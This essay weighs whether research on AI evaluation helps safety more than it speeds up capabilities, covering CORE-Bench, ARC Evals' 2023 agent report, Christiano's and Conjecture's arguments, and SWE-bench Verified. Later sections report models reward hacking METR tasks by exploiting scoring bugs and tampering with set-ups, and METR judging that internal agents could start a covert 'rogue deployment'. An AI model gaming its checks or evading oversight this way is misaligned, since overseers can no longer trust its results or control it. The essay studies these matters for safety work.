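# Does research on AI evaluation methods help safety more than it speeds up capabilities?

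## What the question means and how an answer could be tested

AI companies, and the governments and researchers who monitor them, learn what a system can do mostly by testing it. An *evaluation* is the whole testing procedure: the tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, the grading and the analysis. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Research on evaluation methods is work on how to measure well, as distinct from running tests. It includes statistics, the design of grading, audits of existing benchmarks, and *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a system to show the most it can do.

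Much of the demand for this research comes from people who worry that advanced AI could cause serious harm, because safety decisions rely on test results. But companies also use test results to build stronger systems. If better measurement speeds up the development of those systems more than it improves their safeguards, a funder who cares about safety may be paying for the wrong research.

### A grader that rejected correct answers

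The benchmark CORE-Bench gives an AI agent (a language model that works through a task step by step with software tools) the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. A *grader* then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Graders can be people or language models, but CORE-Bench uses a program that compares numbers. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 42%. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the score was low partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the software around the model was changed.

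*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Sayash Kapoor, 2025), the benchmark team's account, attributes the rise to two changes. Most of it, from 42% to 78%, came from a new *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The rest came from correcting the grading. The team had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around the three results. When a paper's code produced the same number each time, the interval had no width, so tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Other tasks had instructions so vague that a reasonable reading led to an answer marked wrong. The team regraded eight tasks and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. Nobody had noticed these faults when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists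 both the automatic grader's score of 77.78% and the score of 95.5% after people checked the answers.

*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats it as a property of the interpretation, not of the test alone, and writes it as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* and assumptions *A* together justify an inference *I*. In the CORE-Bench case, *M* was accurate because the agent did get 42% under the grader's rule. The inference that Opus 4.5 could reproduce fewer than half of such papers failed because two assumptions were false: that the grader accepts right answers and that the scaffold lets the model show its ability. The ranking was also misleading, since in the old scaffold Opus 4.5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.1, which had reached 51%.

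Even with a perfect grader, the test items have to be a fair and large enough sample of the tasks people care about, and the model must not have been trained on them. *Contamination*, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, violates the second condition. The usual remedy is a *held-out set* of items that developers never see in advance. Kapoor's team kept back a second selection of papers for this purpose and opened it for testing once agents passed 80%.

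Both sides of the debate can cite this repair as evidence. Outsiders learned that a model could already automate a piece of scientific work far better than the leaderboard had shown. Anthropic, whose researcher Nicholas Carlini found the faults, got a much better score for its product. Neither fact establishes whether the repair made the next model arrive sooner.

### Three activities under one name

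People in this debate often use "evals" to mean any of three activities. The first is building new tests of capability, such as harder mathematics or longer programming tasks. The second is building tests of danger or alignment. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* checks whether a system could do serious harm or help someone do it, and an *alignment evaluation* checks how a system tends to behave, for example whether it deceives or cheats. The third is work on the methods behind any of these tests, such as how to compute error bars, check a grader or detect contamination.

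Research that helps safety can be hard to separate from research that speeds up capabilities. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a 2025 call for proposals from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, lists the abilities it considers relevant to catastrophe. The first is AI research and development, meaning the work of top AI researchers and engineers. A safety funder can use a test of that ability as a warning that progress might outrun society's capacity to adapt, while a company that wants AI to do its research can use the same test as a product goal. The call also has a separate area for the science of evaluation, which accepts proposals on capabilities in general, provided that the results could carry over to the risky ones.

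### How weak the measurements are

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the research literature handles validity. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. A language model narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

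Of these articles, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. From the rest, readers cannot tell whether a two-point gap between models is due to chance. Just over half of all the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often had this problem. Fewer than one in ten articles used complete real-world tasks.

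These figures describe what authors reported, which is not quite the same as whether their tests work, since a benchmark without error bars can still be valid. The reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524 on the 46 articles that two people read), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests with the same label rank the models in the same order. Safety benchmarks with a shared label often agreed only weakly. Some of the tests may be faulty, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of reasoning often agreed with tests of knowledge about as closely as with each other. BBQ-accuracy, a widely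 used measure of bias, tracked the reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests, and it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new commercial model. Safety probably has more to gain from better methods, at least at the start, because a developer can work with a rough measure of general ability, while someone deciding whether a particular model is safe for a particular use needs more precise measurements.

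### Routes to safety and routes to acceleration

Better measurement can help safety by informing developers' decisions. Many developers have promised to add safeguards or pause when a system reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which the developer or a law requires stronger protection. Some also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An elicitation failure like the one on CORE-Bench could make a system appear to be below a threshold it had already crossed. Legislators and regulators face the same problem when they base legal duties on measured capability. Public tests can also give people outside the companies a shared picture of what AI can do, which matters because experts disagree widely about where it is heading. Alignment researchers need measures of their own, too. Hendrycks and Mazeika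 (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and draw large communities to work on them.

Each of these routes depends on somebody acting on the result. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, doubts that this happens often. Ngo expects model releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents to prompt action much better than evaluations do, and asks anyone designing a safety test to work out first what response it should trigger.

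*Acceleration* is how much sooner more capable AI arrives because of a piece of work. Evaluation research can most obviously cause it by giving developers better feedback. In *hill-climbing*, developers change a system repeatedly and keep the changes that raise a score. Anthropic recommends this practice to its customers and writes that evaluations "help accelerate development". It says a team with good tests can move to a new model in days while its competitors spend weeks checking. If a program can grade attempts at a test automatically, developers can also use the grades as rewards in training. Fixing a grader that rejects correct answers then improves those rewards.

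The remaining routes are about money and prestige. High scores can persuade investors that a product has a future. Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher, observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives cite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. Public rankings also lead companies to compete for first place, whether or not the task is useful. Hardt's example is the competition to build the program that was best at telling spaniel breeds apart.

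### Why benchmarks have a reputation for speeding up research

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech-recognition researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit. Mark Liberman, in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of the field, recalls that the letter devastated American speech-recognition research. In 1986 Charles Wayne began a new speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Every participating group got the same training and test material and the same automatic metric, at first mainly to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid glamour and deceit. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

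This programme of measurement began as a check on exaggeration, but it also sped up the field. It lowered the barrier for newcomers and gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress to justify decades of stable funding. Small improvements accumulated until speech recognition worked. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites the linguist Kenneth Church for the view that a key benefit was hill-climbing, since researchers no longer had to wait for infrequent evaluations to learn whether an idea had helped.

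ImageNet is the more famous case. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million labelled images to train on. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the best classification error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, and thinks the field might have taken many more years to embrace it without striking results on a test that everyone understood. This is a participant's judgement, and we can't observe how the field would have developed without ImageNet. The contest also supplied the training images, so the progress was not due to measurement alone.

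In this history, shared benchmarks contributed much more to progress than better evaluation methods did. Hardt points out that the benchmarks followed no scientific principles, and that practitioners put test sets on the internet when statisticians would have locked them away. Progress came anyway, because rankings carried over. A model that beat another on ImageNet usually beat it on other image collections too, even though the accuracy figures did not transfer. A ranking is enough for developers improving a model, since they only need to know whether the latest change helped. Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires measuring its absolute level of capability. If that difference still held, research that makes such measurements trustworthy would help safety decisions more than it would help developers.

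Model rankings may no longer be reliable. Hardt notes that companies now train models on much of the web, so a weaker model can rank higher because it saw more material resembling the test. Adding a weak model to a ranking that combines many tasks can also change the order at the top. The reversal between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench fits this pattern. Developers who can no longer trust rankings have their own reasons to want better evaluation methods.

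### Steiner's question and the replies

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, once asked colleagues why anyone would count capability benchmarks in programming and research as safety work. Steiner could not see who on the safety side needed to know how good models are at machine-learning tasks, and wondered whether the results were for legislators, or for police deciding when to raid a data centre. Steiner thought the benchmarks would plainly help someone building an AI that does machine-learning research, because they would show where to improve it. Steiner made an exception for tests related to biological weapons, because a company that uses them to make its product safer is doing what everyone wants.

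People who replied in defence of such benchmarks argued that they could help with policy. Anyone who wants to restrict AI at some point has to define that point, and politicians who doubt that AI will matter much may still agree to rules that take effect only if a test shows that it does. The defenders also doubted that public benchmarks would speed up capabilities much, because the leading companies already have plenty of internal tests and would learn little from a public one, though everyone else would learn a good deal. One defender thought extra benchmarks were extremely unlikely to make a significant difference to the pace of progress, but added that building them was probably not the most effective choice for someone who wants to work on safety. A more doubtful commenter pointed out that a test designed to convince sceptics will also convince sceptical investors.

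The two camps differ partly on a fact, namely how much developers lack good tests of their own.

### Net-positive, proportionate, or the best use of money

*Safetywashing* (2024) defines *differential progress* in AI as improving safety properties more than overall capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a researcher who can raise a model's score on a safety measure without improving its general capabilities, or by making it more capable overall. They call the unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality" and advise researchers to measure their effects on both safety and capabilities.

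That advice suits a new training method, but measuring a model doesn't change it, so the effects of measurement depend on what people do with the results. Let Δ*S* be how much further along safety is with the work than it would be without it, and let Δ*C* be the same difference for capabilities. Differential progress requires Δ*S* to be larger than Δ*C* on some common scale, such as weeks gained.

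A hypothetical grant might bring one safeguard forward by six weeks and more capable AI forward by two. The safety gain is three times the acceleration, but the grant could still do net harm, because earlier AI leaves less time for every other kind of preparation, while the six weeks help only one safeguard. Even if the grant did more good than harm, the same money spent on computer security might have gained ten weeks without speeding up AI.

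A survey from 2023 shows why it helps to keep these questions apart. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* describes how Ajeya Cotra consulted 47 senior people working on existential risk from AI before Open Philanthropy invited proposals for measuring the real-world abilities of language models. Cotra, who led the effort, told them that the work would probably make superhuman AI arrive sooner but that the benefits outweighed the harm, and asked whether they agreed. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Cotra had asked them to ignore opportunity cost, so their answers covered only whether the grants would do more good than harm. Daniel Kokotajlo answered "positive", as confidently as he ever does on such matters, but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do. Nate Soares had no idea,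 and feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security when nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad news. These are informed opinions, but the funder picked the people it asked, and they answered before the grants had produced anything.

Evidence about the effects of evaluation research has to come from how people use the tests. Evidence that a test helped safety would be a decision that changed because of its result, such as a developer adding a safeguard or a regulator applying a legal duty, with some reason to think that the outcome would have been different without the test. Evidence that it sped up capabilities would be a developer who trained on the test or tuned a system against it when private tests would not have served as well, or an investor who provided money because of a score. A benchmark that appears only in a company's launch announcement is weak evidence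 of faster research, though it may have helped to raise money. A test for dangers likewise has not yet improved safety if nobody has acted on its results.

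## The 2023 dispute over publishing what language models can do

In 2023 ARC Evals, one of the first groups to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, had to decide how much of its work to publish. It was then part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center and is now a separate organisation, METR, best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The group's staff wanted companies and governments to know what language models could do, but a full account of the tests might also have helped people build more capable agents. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) argued for dangerous-capability evaluations and already discussed how such work could cause unintended harm. The dispute over ARC Evals' report was more specific, and some of the people involved gave numerical estimates of the harms and benefits.

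### What ARC Evals published and what it withheld

Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher at ARC Evals, announced the group's first public report on 1 August 2023 in *ARC Evals new report*. The researchers tested whether an agent could acquire money and computers, copy itself and cope with unexpected obstacles, because an AI that did all this without limit might be very hard to control. They gave 12 tasks to four agents built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In one task, an agent had to obtain a volunteer student's Harvard password by researching the student, designing a fake login page and writing a convincing email. The researchers made sure that nothing reached outsiders. The agent made crucial mistakes on this task, and across all 12 the agents completed only the easiest. ARC Evals concluded that casual users were unlikely to be able to build a dangerous autonomous agent from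 either model, but warned that its agents did not show the models' full abilities.

The report left out complete transcripts of the agents' runs and detailed accounts of where the agents did well or badly. ARC Evals gave its reasons on 18 August in *Managing risks of our own work*. It already knew of one case in which its work had inspired a builder of agents. The *system card* OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document about the model's safety testing, briefly described ARC Evals' earlier experiments. Toran Bruce Richards said this description had inspired his program Auto-GPT, which lets a language model pursue a goal by planning and acting repeatedly on its own. ARC Evals thought somebody would have written a similar program soon anyway, since the makers of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had started earlier and independently.

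ARC Evals' best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk overall and do little to advance dangerous capabilities. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would approve. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public discussion, so the group chose to be cautious for the time being. Safety researchers could ask for the withheld material, and the group planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers. This kept the details from independent programmers like Richards but gave some to the companies with the most money to spend on agents. The arrangement makes sense if those companies needed the material for their own safety testing, or would have learned little from it about building agents.

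ARC Evals also appointed a group of outside advisers. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* commits the organisation to imposing risks on society only when they are small compared with those AI developers impose, and when the benefits are in proportion. The comparison with developers is lenient, because it lets an evaluator take more risk as the companies become more reckless. The committee could advise on the most dangerous decisions and criticise the organisation in public, but could not overrule anyone. Its influence therefore depended on whether members were willing to embarrass the people who had appointed them.

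Outsiders soon got similar results with public tools. One reader of the announcement, surprised that GPT-4 had failed to write a program that counts the dogs in a picture, gave the task to ChatGPT, passed back only the error messages, and got reasonable results. ARC Evals replied that some of its own agents had also solved the task or come close. In earlier versions of the tests, people could step in and fix small problems, but the new rules did not allow this, so an agent could nearly finish a task and then fail over something trivial. Within about a month, another outsider had built a comparable agent and tried it on most of the tasks, as described in *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*.

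The restrictions did not last long either. By early January 2024, a revised version of the report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023), linked to full transcripts and printed the agents' prompts. In March, METR (2024) released example agents for other evaluators to use and wrote that it expected AI companies to have significantly better ones. Withholding the details could therefore have delayed others by at most about five months, and probably by much less, since a motivated outsider needed only about one month to build something similar.

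### Christiano's argument for sharing more

Paul Christiano, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, had helped start ARC Evals and thought it should be considerably more open. In an essay written shortly before the report came out, Christiano argued that evaluators should share their tasks, their results, their observations about what agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. Christiano was speaking personally and did not consider the argument complete.

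The essay begins with agents, which in 2023 were usually ordinary language models inside scaffolds that divided a job into steps written in plain language. Christiano considered this an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. People can read the steps and see what the system is doing. The model picks steps that a person would approve of, so it should avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. A good scaffold also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a smaller, weaker model, which Christiano thought less likely to learn to deceive its trainers. At any given level of ability, Christiano therefore preferred better scaffolds to bigger models.

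Christiano also worried about an *overhang*, a stock of easy improvements that companies hadn't made yet but would make quickly once they had a reason to. Companies were spending billions on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a little extra money there could suddenly make AI much more capable. Making some of those improvements early would speed up progress at first and slow it down later, because fewer easy improvements would remain.

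The main benefit of sharing, on this account, is that people understand what AI can do before they have to act on it. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company might wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano expected governments to react largely to evidence about capabilities, unless a dramatic accident came first. Clear evidence would also make reckless policies harder to defend. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

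Publishing evaluations can speed up AI by attracting investment or by showing researchers where to improve their systems. Christiano thought both effects were real but limited. The people most eager to build larger models were already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing power and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would achieve less than it once had. They also knew from daily work what their models could do, so published results would mostly inform everyone else. Recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, which had not required a detailed picture of the models' weaknesses. He also doubted that publishing would bring new ideas forward by much. Several people had independently discovered *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, within two months of GPT-3's release.

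Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, for example, faster progress would add back 2% to 4%. The benefits could be 80% smaller than Christiano supposed and still at least equal the harm. But the estimate assumes that companies and governments will act on what they learn. If they did so only a tenth as often as Christiano expected, the benefits would be 50% to 100% as large as the harm. Ngo's doubt that evaluations lead to action is therefore a serious objection to the estimate, even if Christiano was right about acceleration.

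Christiano did not regard secrecy as the safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could also have catastrophic results. But he wrote that small groups should not act against the general judgement of their field, and that he would have been more doubtful given evidence that most safety researchers opposed sharing.

### How much of the lost time comes back

Christiano's point about the overhang can be written as a short calculation. Suppose a piece of work speeds up AI by one day now, which removes one day of preparation. The work also uses up some easy improvements, so progress slows later, which adds *c* days of preparation. If a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net effect, measured in present days, is *cv* − 1.

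Christiano guessed that *c* was about 0.5 for work on agents, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that *v* was about 2, because he expected more people to work on safety once AI is visibly dangerous, and to have real failures to study. With these numbers 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the later gain cancels the earlier loss, as it does whenever *v* = 1/*c*. With *c* = 0.2 and *v* = 1.5 the result is −0.7, so ten days of acceleration do as much harm as losing seven days of preparation now.

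| Days given back later (*c*) | Net effect if *v* = 1.5 | Net effect if *v* = 2 | Net effect if *v* = 4 | *v* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no value is enough |
| 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.8 | +2.6 | about 1.1 |

A *v* of 4 is plausible on Christiano's view. Christiano thought a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and expected that value to double several more times. But the results in the table run from a total loss to a large gain within the range of *c* that Christiano found reasonable, so the formula can't settle whether faster progress on agents was good or bad in 2023.

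It is more useful for seeing how the answer changes over time. Christiano pointed out that *c* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because if everything happens a day sooner, advanced AI arrives a day sooner. Faster progress now gains time later only in neglected areas. Agents were neglected in 2023, but companies now train their main models to work as agents, so by Christiano's own reasoning *c* should have fallen. *v* should also have fallen, because as dangerous AI gets closer, a day now becomes more like the later, more valuable days. Both changes make acceleration worse than it was when Christiano wrote.

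Even in 2023, Christiano did not recommend speeding up agents on purpose. Companies would look for the same improvements anyway, so it would have been a poor use of effort meant for safety. In an exchange earlier that year, Christiano had said that faster progress became harmful at around GPT-3, which came out in 2020. In Christiano's view, the time given back made acceleration less harmful than it looked, but did not make it good. A commenter on the essay pointed out that one could reject the argument about agents and still favour publishing evaluations, because the benefit of better understanding might outweigh the harm by itself. Christiano agreed, and thought that the parts about understanding should perhaps have come first.

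### Conjecture's objection

Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment, had made the opposing case in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* in February 2023, some months before Christiano's essay. It was answering Christiano's earlier defence of research on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Christiano had argued that others would have developed the method anyway and that holding it back would create an overhang. He repeated both arguments in his essay on sharing.

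Conjecture replied that nobody should assume that others are about to make the same discovery, since few researchers worked at the leading edge of the field. If each of them used that assumption to excuse a small acceleration, the accelerations would add up. Conjecture also denied that removing an overhang differs from advancing capabilities. It said that a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon had known about chain of thought for a few years before companies began to train models to use it, and that this delay had slowed progress drastically. Conjecture argued that we have no theory of which level of capability is safe, and it compared every advance to rolling a die that is weighted more heavily against us each time.

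Readers disputed the history, though neither side offered measurements. One replied that chain of thought became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that people inside AI companies had discussed it many times before, so the delay had made almost no difference.

Conjecture drew capabilities as an exponential curve and argued that even a slight push early on could bring catastrophe much closer. But if capability grows as *C*(*t*) = *C*₀*e*^(*gt*), multiplying it by a factor *k* brings every later milestone forward by ln(*k*)/*g*, whenever the push happens. If capability doubles each year, a 10% improvement now or in five years brings later milestones forward by about 50 days. Commenters raised this objection to the graph, and one noted that the "small" push it showed cut the time left before catastrophe by between a third and a half.

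Another commenter suggested that the claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential, and it does. Suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to the square of capability, as could happen if AI systems helped to build their successors. Capability would then grow without limit as a definite date approached. If that date is *R* years away, multiplying capability by *k* cuts the remaining time to *R*/*k*. A 10% improvement brings the date forward by almost eleven months when ten years remain, but by only about two months when two years remain. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research therefore has more reason than most to worry about early acceleration.

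Finally, Conjecture argued that safety researchers should demand overwhelming evidence before doing work that advances capabilities, because money and prestige reward such work and one group can go ahead without asking anyone else. One critic replied that Conjecture was demanding more scrutiny instead of estimating how large the effects are. Another tried to estimate them, and put the harm from acceleration at between 1% and 10% of the value of safety research in general. Christiano put the harm from sharing information about capabilities at 10% to 20% of the benefit. If both guesses are roughly right, measuring capabilities is still worthwhile but carries more risk of acceleration than most safety work.

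Conjecture's rule also fits ARC Evals' scaffolds and prompts much better than its test results. Anyone who copies a good scaffold or prompt gets a more capable agent. Publishing a test result doesn't by itself make an agent more capable, and withholding it leaves companies and governments worse informed, so it's hard to see why the whole burden should fall on those who want to publish it.

Christiano's essay also drew objections. One reader wanted to judge each test by what people would otherwise have tried. In this view, running an agent with destructive instructions under supervision makes sense if somebody is about to do the same on the open internet, but is harder to justify if nobody would have tried it for years. Another reader feared that companies would compete for the best results on ARC Evals' tasks to prove their model was the most capable, and suggested publishing only the best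 performance on each task across all the models. ARC Evals answered that it had reported only how many of the four agents completed each task, which also made it difficult to compare companies. A further objection, to the overhang argument, was that practice with agents in 2023 might teach people to make better use of later, stronger models, which would speed up later progress instead of slowing it.

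### What happened to the premise about safe agents

In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this discussion took place, doubted that agents would go on working through steps that people could follow. Habryka thought the quickest way to improve agents was *reinforcement learning* on complicated tasks, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Habryka predicted that this would make agents among the hardest kinds of AI to inspect or align. Christiano expected such training to improve agents only marginally, and offered to bet on whether AI would go on imitating human steps. The two still agreed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

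Christiano had also written that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. That turned out to be wrong. By mid-2025, models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they understood users would not want it, so the cause was not misunderstanding. Researchers who built a set of tests for this behaviour found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit flaws in the tasks substantially more often. Countermeasures applied while the models were in use reduced the cheating but did not end it.

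Asking a model for honest work does not always help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI catastrophe, reports a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. MIRI also describes a case at OpenAI in which a program that scored outputs during training happened to give higher scores to text about goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used the resulting text to train further models, which also mentioned them excessively.

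The prediction that people would be able to follow the agents' reasoning has held up better. In experiments that gave models clues to the right answer, METR looked at whether the models' written reasoning revealed that they had used the clues. When a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that it had done so, according to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Monitoring was more reliable for complex reasoning than for simple reasoning. This gives some support to Christiano's expectation that agents trained with reinforcement learning would go on reasoning in steps that at least looked comprehensible. But agents can still plan to cheat when their reasoning is readable, and Christiano's case for agents had rested on both claims.

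Christiano's essay was about improving scaffolds, and he told Habryka that it did not cover training agents from end to end. But companies both improved scaffolds and trained agents end to end. Anyone who helped make agents commercially attractive in 2023 also gave companies a reason to train them with reinforcement learning, and one commenter had warned of that pressure at the time.

The essay's argument about understanding held up better over these years. Evaluators tested agents and found that they cheat, and that their reasoning often reveals it. In 2023, ARC Evals found that agents could manage only the easiest steps towards surviving on their own. METR has since gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents these companies were using internally plausibly had the ability and the motive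 to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. Companies and governments can prepare for this change only if someone keeps measuring it, though measuring it does not prove that they have prepared.

### What Cotra's survey can show

Christiano believed that most researchers concerned with AI safety favoured sharing. Within weeks, Ajeya Cotra asked some of them a similar question in a survey for Open Philanthropy. Cotra was preparing a call for proposals modelled on ARC Evals' work. It later became two calls, one for benchmarks that test agents on realistic tasks and another for broader studies and forecasts of what language models can do and how they affect the world.

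The survey was meant to guard against the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic is likely to take it, even if most of the others would advise against it. Cotra wanted to know whether most well-informed people would have stopped the calls. Of the 30 people who replied, 11 were positive and 14 leaned positive.

Their first reactions were more divided. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. At least nine people must therefore have started out neutral, torn or negative and come to favour the idea after thinking about it. Adam Gleave, Michael Aird and Habryka, who allowed Cotra to publish their answers, all went from torn to leaning positive.

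Habryka's support depended on what the grants would pay for. He thought fine-tuning a model for less than about $1 million was probably good on balance, but spending $5 million to train leading models in many different game environments seemed bad to him because it would advance the agents that the grants were supposed to help measure. Jonathan Uesato was positive about the calls and even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, which focus more on safety, are easier to interpret and do less to advance AI in general. Both answers imply that the details of a grant matter more than whether it is called evaluation.

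Nate Soares had no idea whether the calls would do good and doubted that evaluations would measure the real problems. Soares would have preferred hard limits on the capabilities of current AI and a start on alternative approaches. Evaluations could help set such limits and check that companies obeyed them, but Soares did not expect people to use them that way. Daniel Kokotajlo favoured the calls but warned that this was not a confident judgement. Both suspected there were better things to do.

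Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, a majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been favourable, so the low response rate matters less than the choice of the 47. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and sceptics, but critics outside the community that works on existential risk had no vote. The respondents included Christiano and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which builds the kind of systems that the grant-funded work would measure. Cotra disclosed being married to Christiano and barred ARC Evals from applying for the money. Cotra has since joined the technical staff of METR.

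Cotra's email also gave Cotra's own view before asking for others', and linked to a page of reasons. Twenty-five respondents rated their views as largely independent (4 or 5 on a five-point scale). But people who have read the same arguments for years can share the same mistakes, so the 30 answers are weaker evidence than 30 fully independent ones would be. The survey does show that Open Philanthropy was not overriding the community it consulted. It is much weaker evidence that the community was right, and because it set opportunity cost aside, it can't show that the grants were a good use of money.

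Open Philanthropy issued both calls in 2023 and another on the same subject in 2025. In the survey, Cotra had asked whether the work would be positive or negative, but not by how much. A respondent who thought the benefits were ten times the harm could have given the same answer as one who thought the benefits were barely larger, so the results can't confirm Christiano's ratio.

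## SWE-bench Verified: a repaired test that became a target

In 2023 both sides were guessing at what better measurement would do. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified has a longer record. OpenAI produced it in 2024 by repairing an academic test, partly for its own safety assessments. AI companies then quoted their scores on it when releasing new models, until OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026.

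### How a task works

SWE-bench draws its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs or request features in *issues* and propose changes to the code in *pull requests*. A project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge each change. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They looked for merged changes that resolved an issue and altered the project's tests, then ran those tests on the code before and after each change. They kept a change only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

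For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write a change without seeing the tests. The change counts as correct if the tests that failed before now pass and the other tests still pass. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Jimenez and colleagues wanted the benchmark to influence how developers improved their models. They released another 19,000 tasks from 37 other projects as training material. They also made an easier set of 300 tasks, because they thought the very low scores on the full set might discourage people. The original benchmark was openly a tool for advancing capabilities, and it gained a safety purpose when it was repaired.

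### The 2024 repair

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for tracking dangerous capabilities and responding to them. In 2024 one of its categories was Model Autonomy, and the ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of that category's Medium risk level. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one measure of that ability, but its staff found that agents were failing some tasks that hardly anyone could have solved (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

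In one task, a user of the software library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the function to display a warning, with exact wording, that the setting was obsolete. The programmers had chosen that wording in a discussion the agent could not see.

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers labelled each task separately, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and admitted that this was probably too strict. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

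GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the repaired version. The new set contained more easy tasks, which could explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the repair had removed impossible tasks. The original test had therefore made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI also warned that the tasks came from public websites and that models had probably seen them in training.

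### From standard figure to withdrawal

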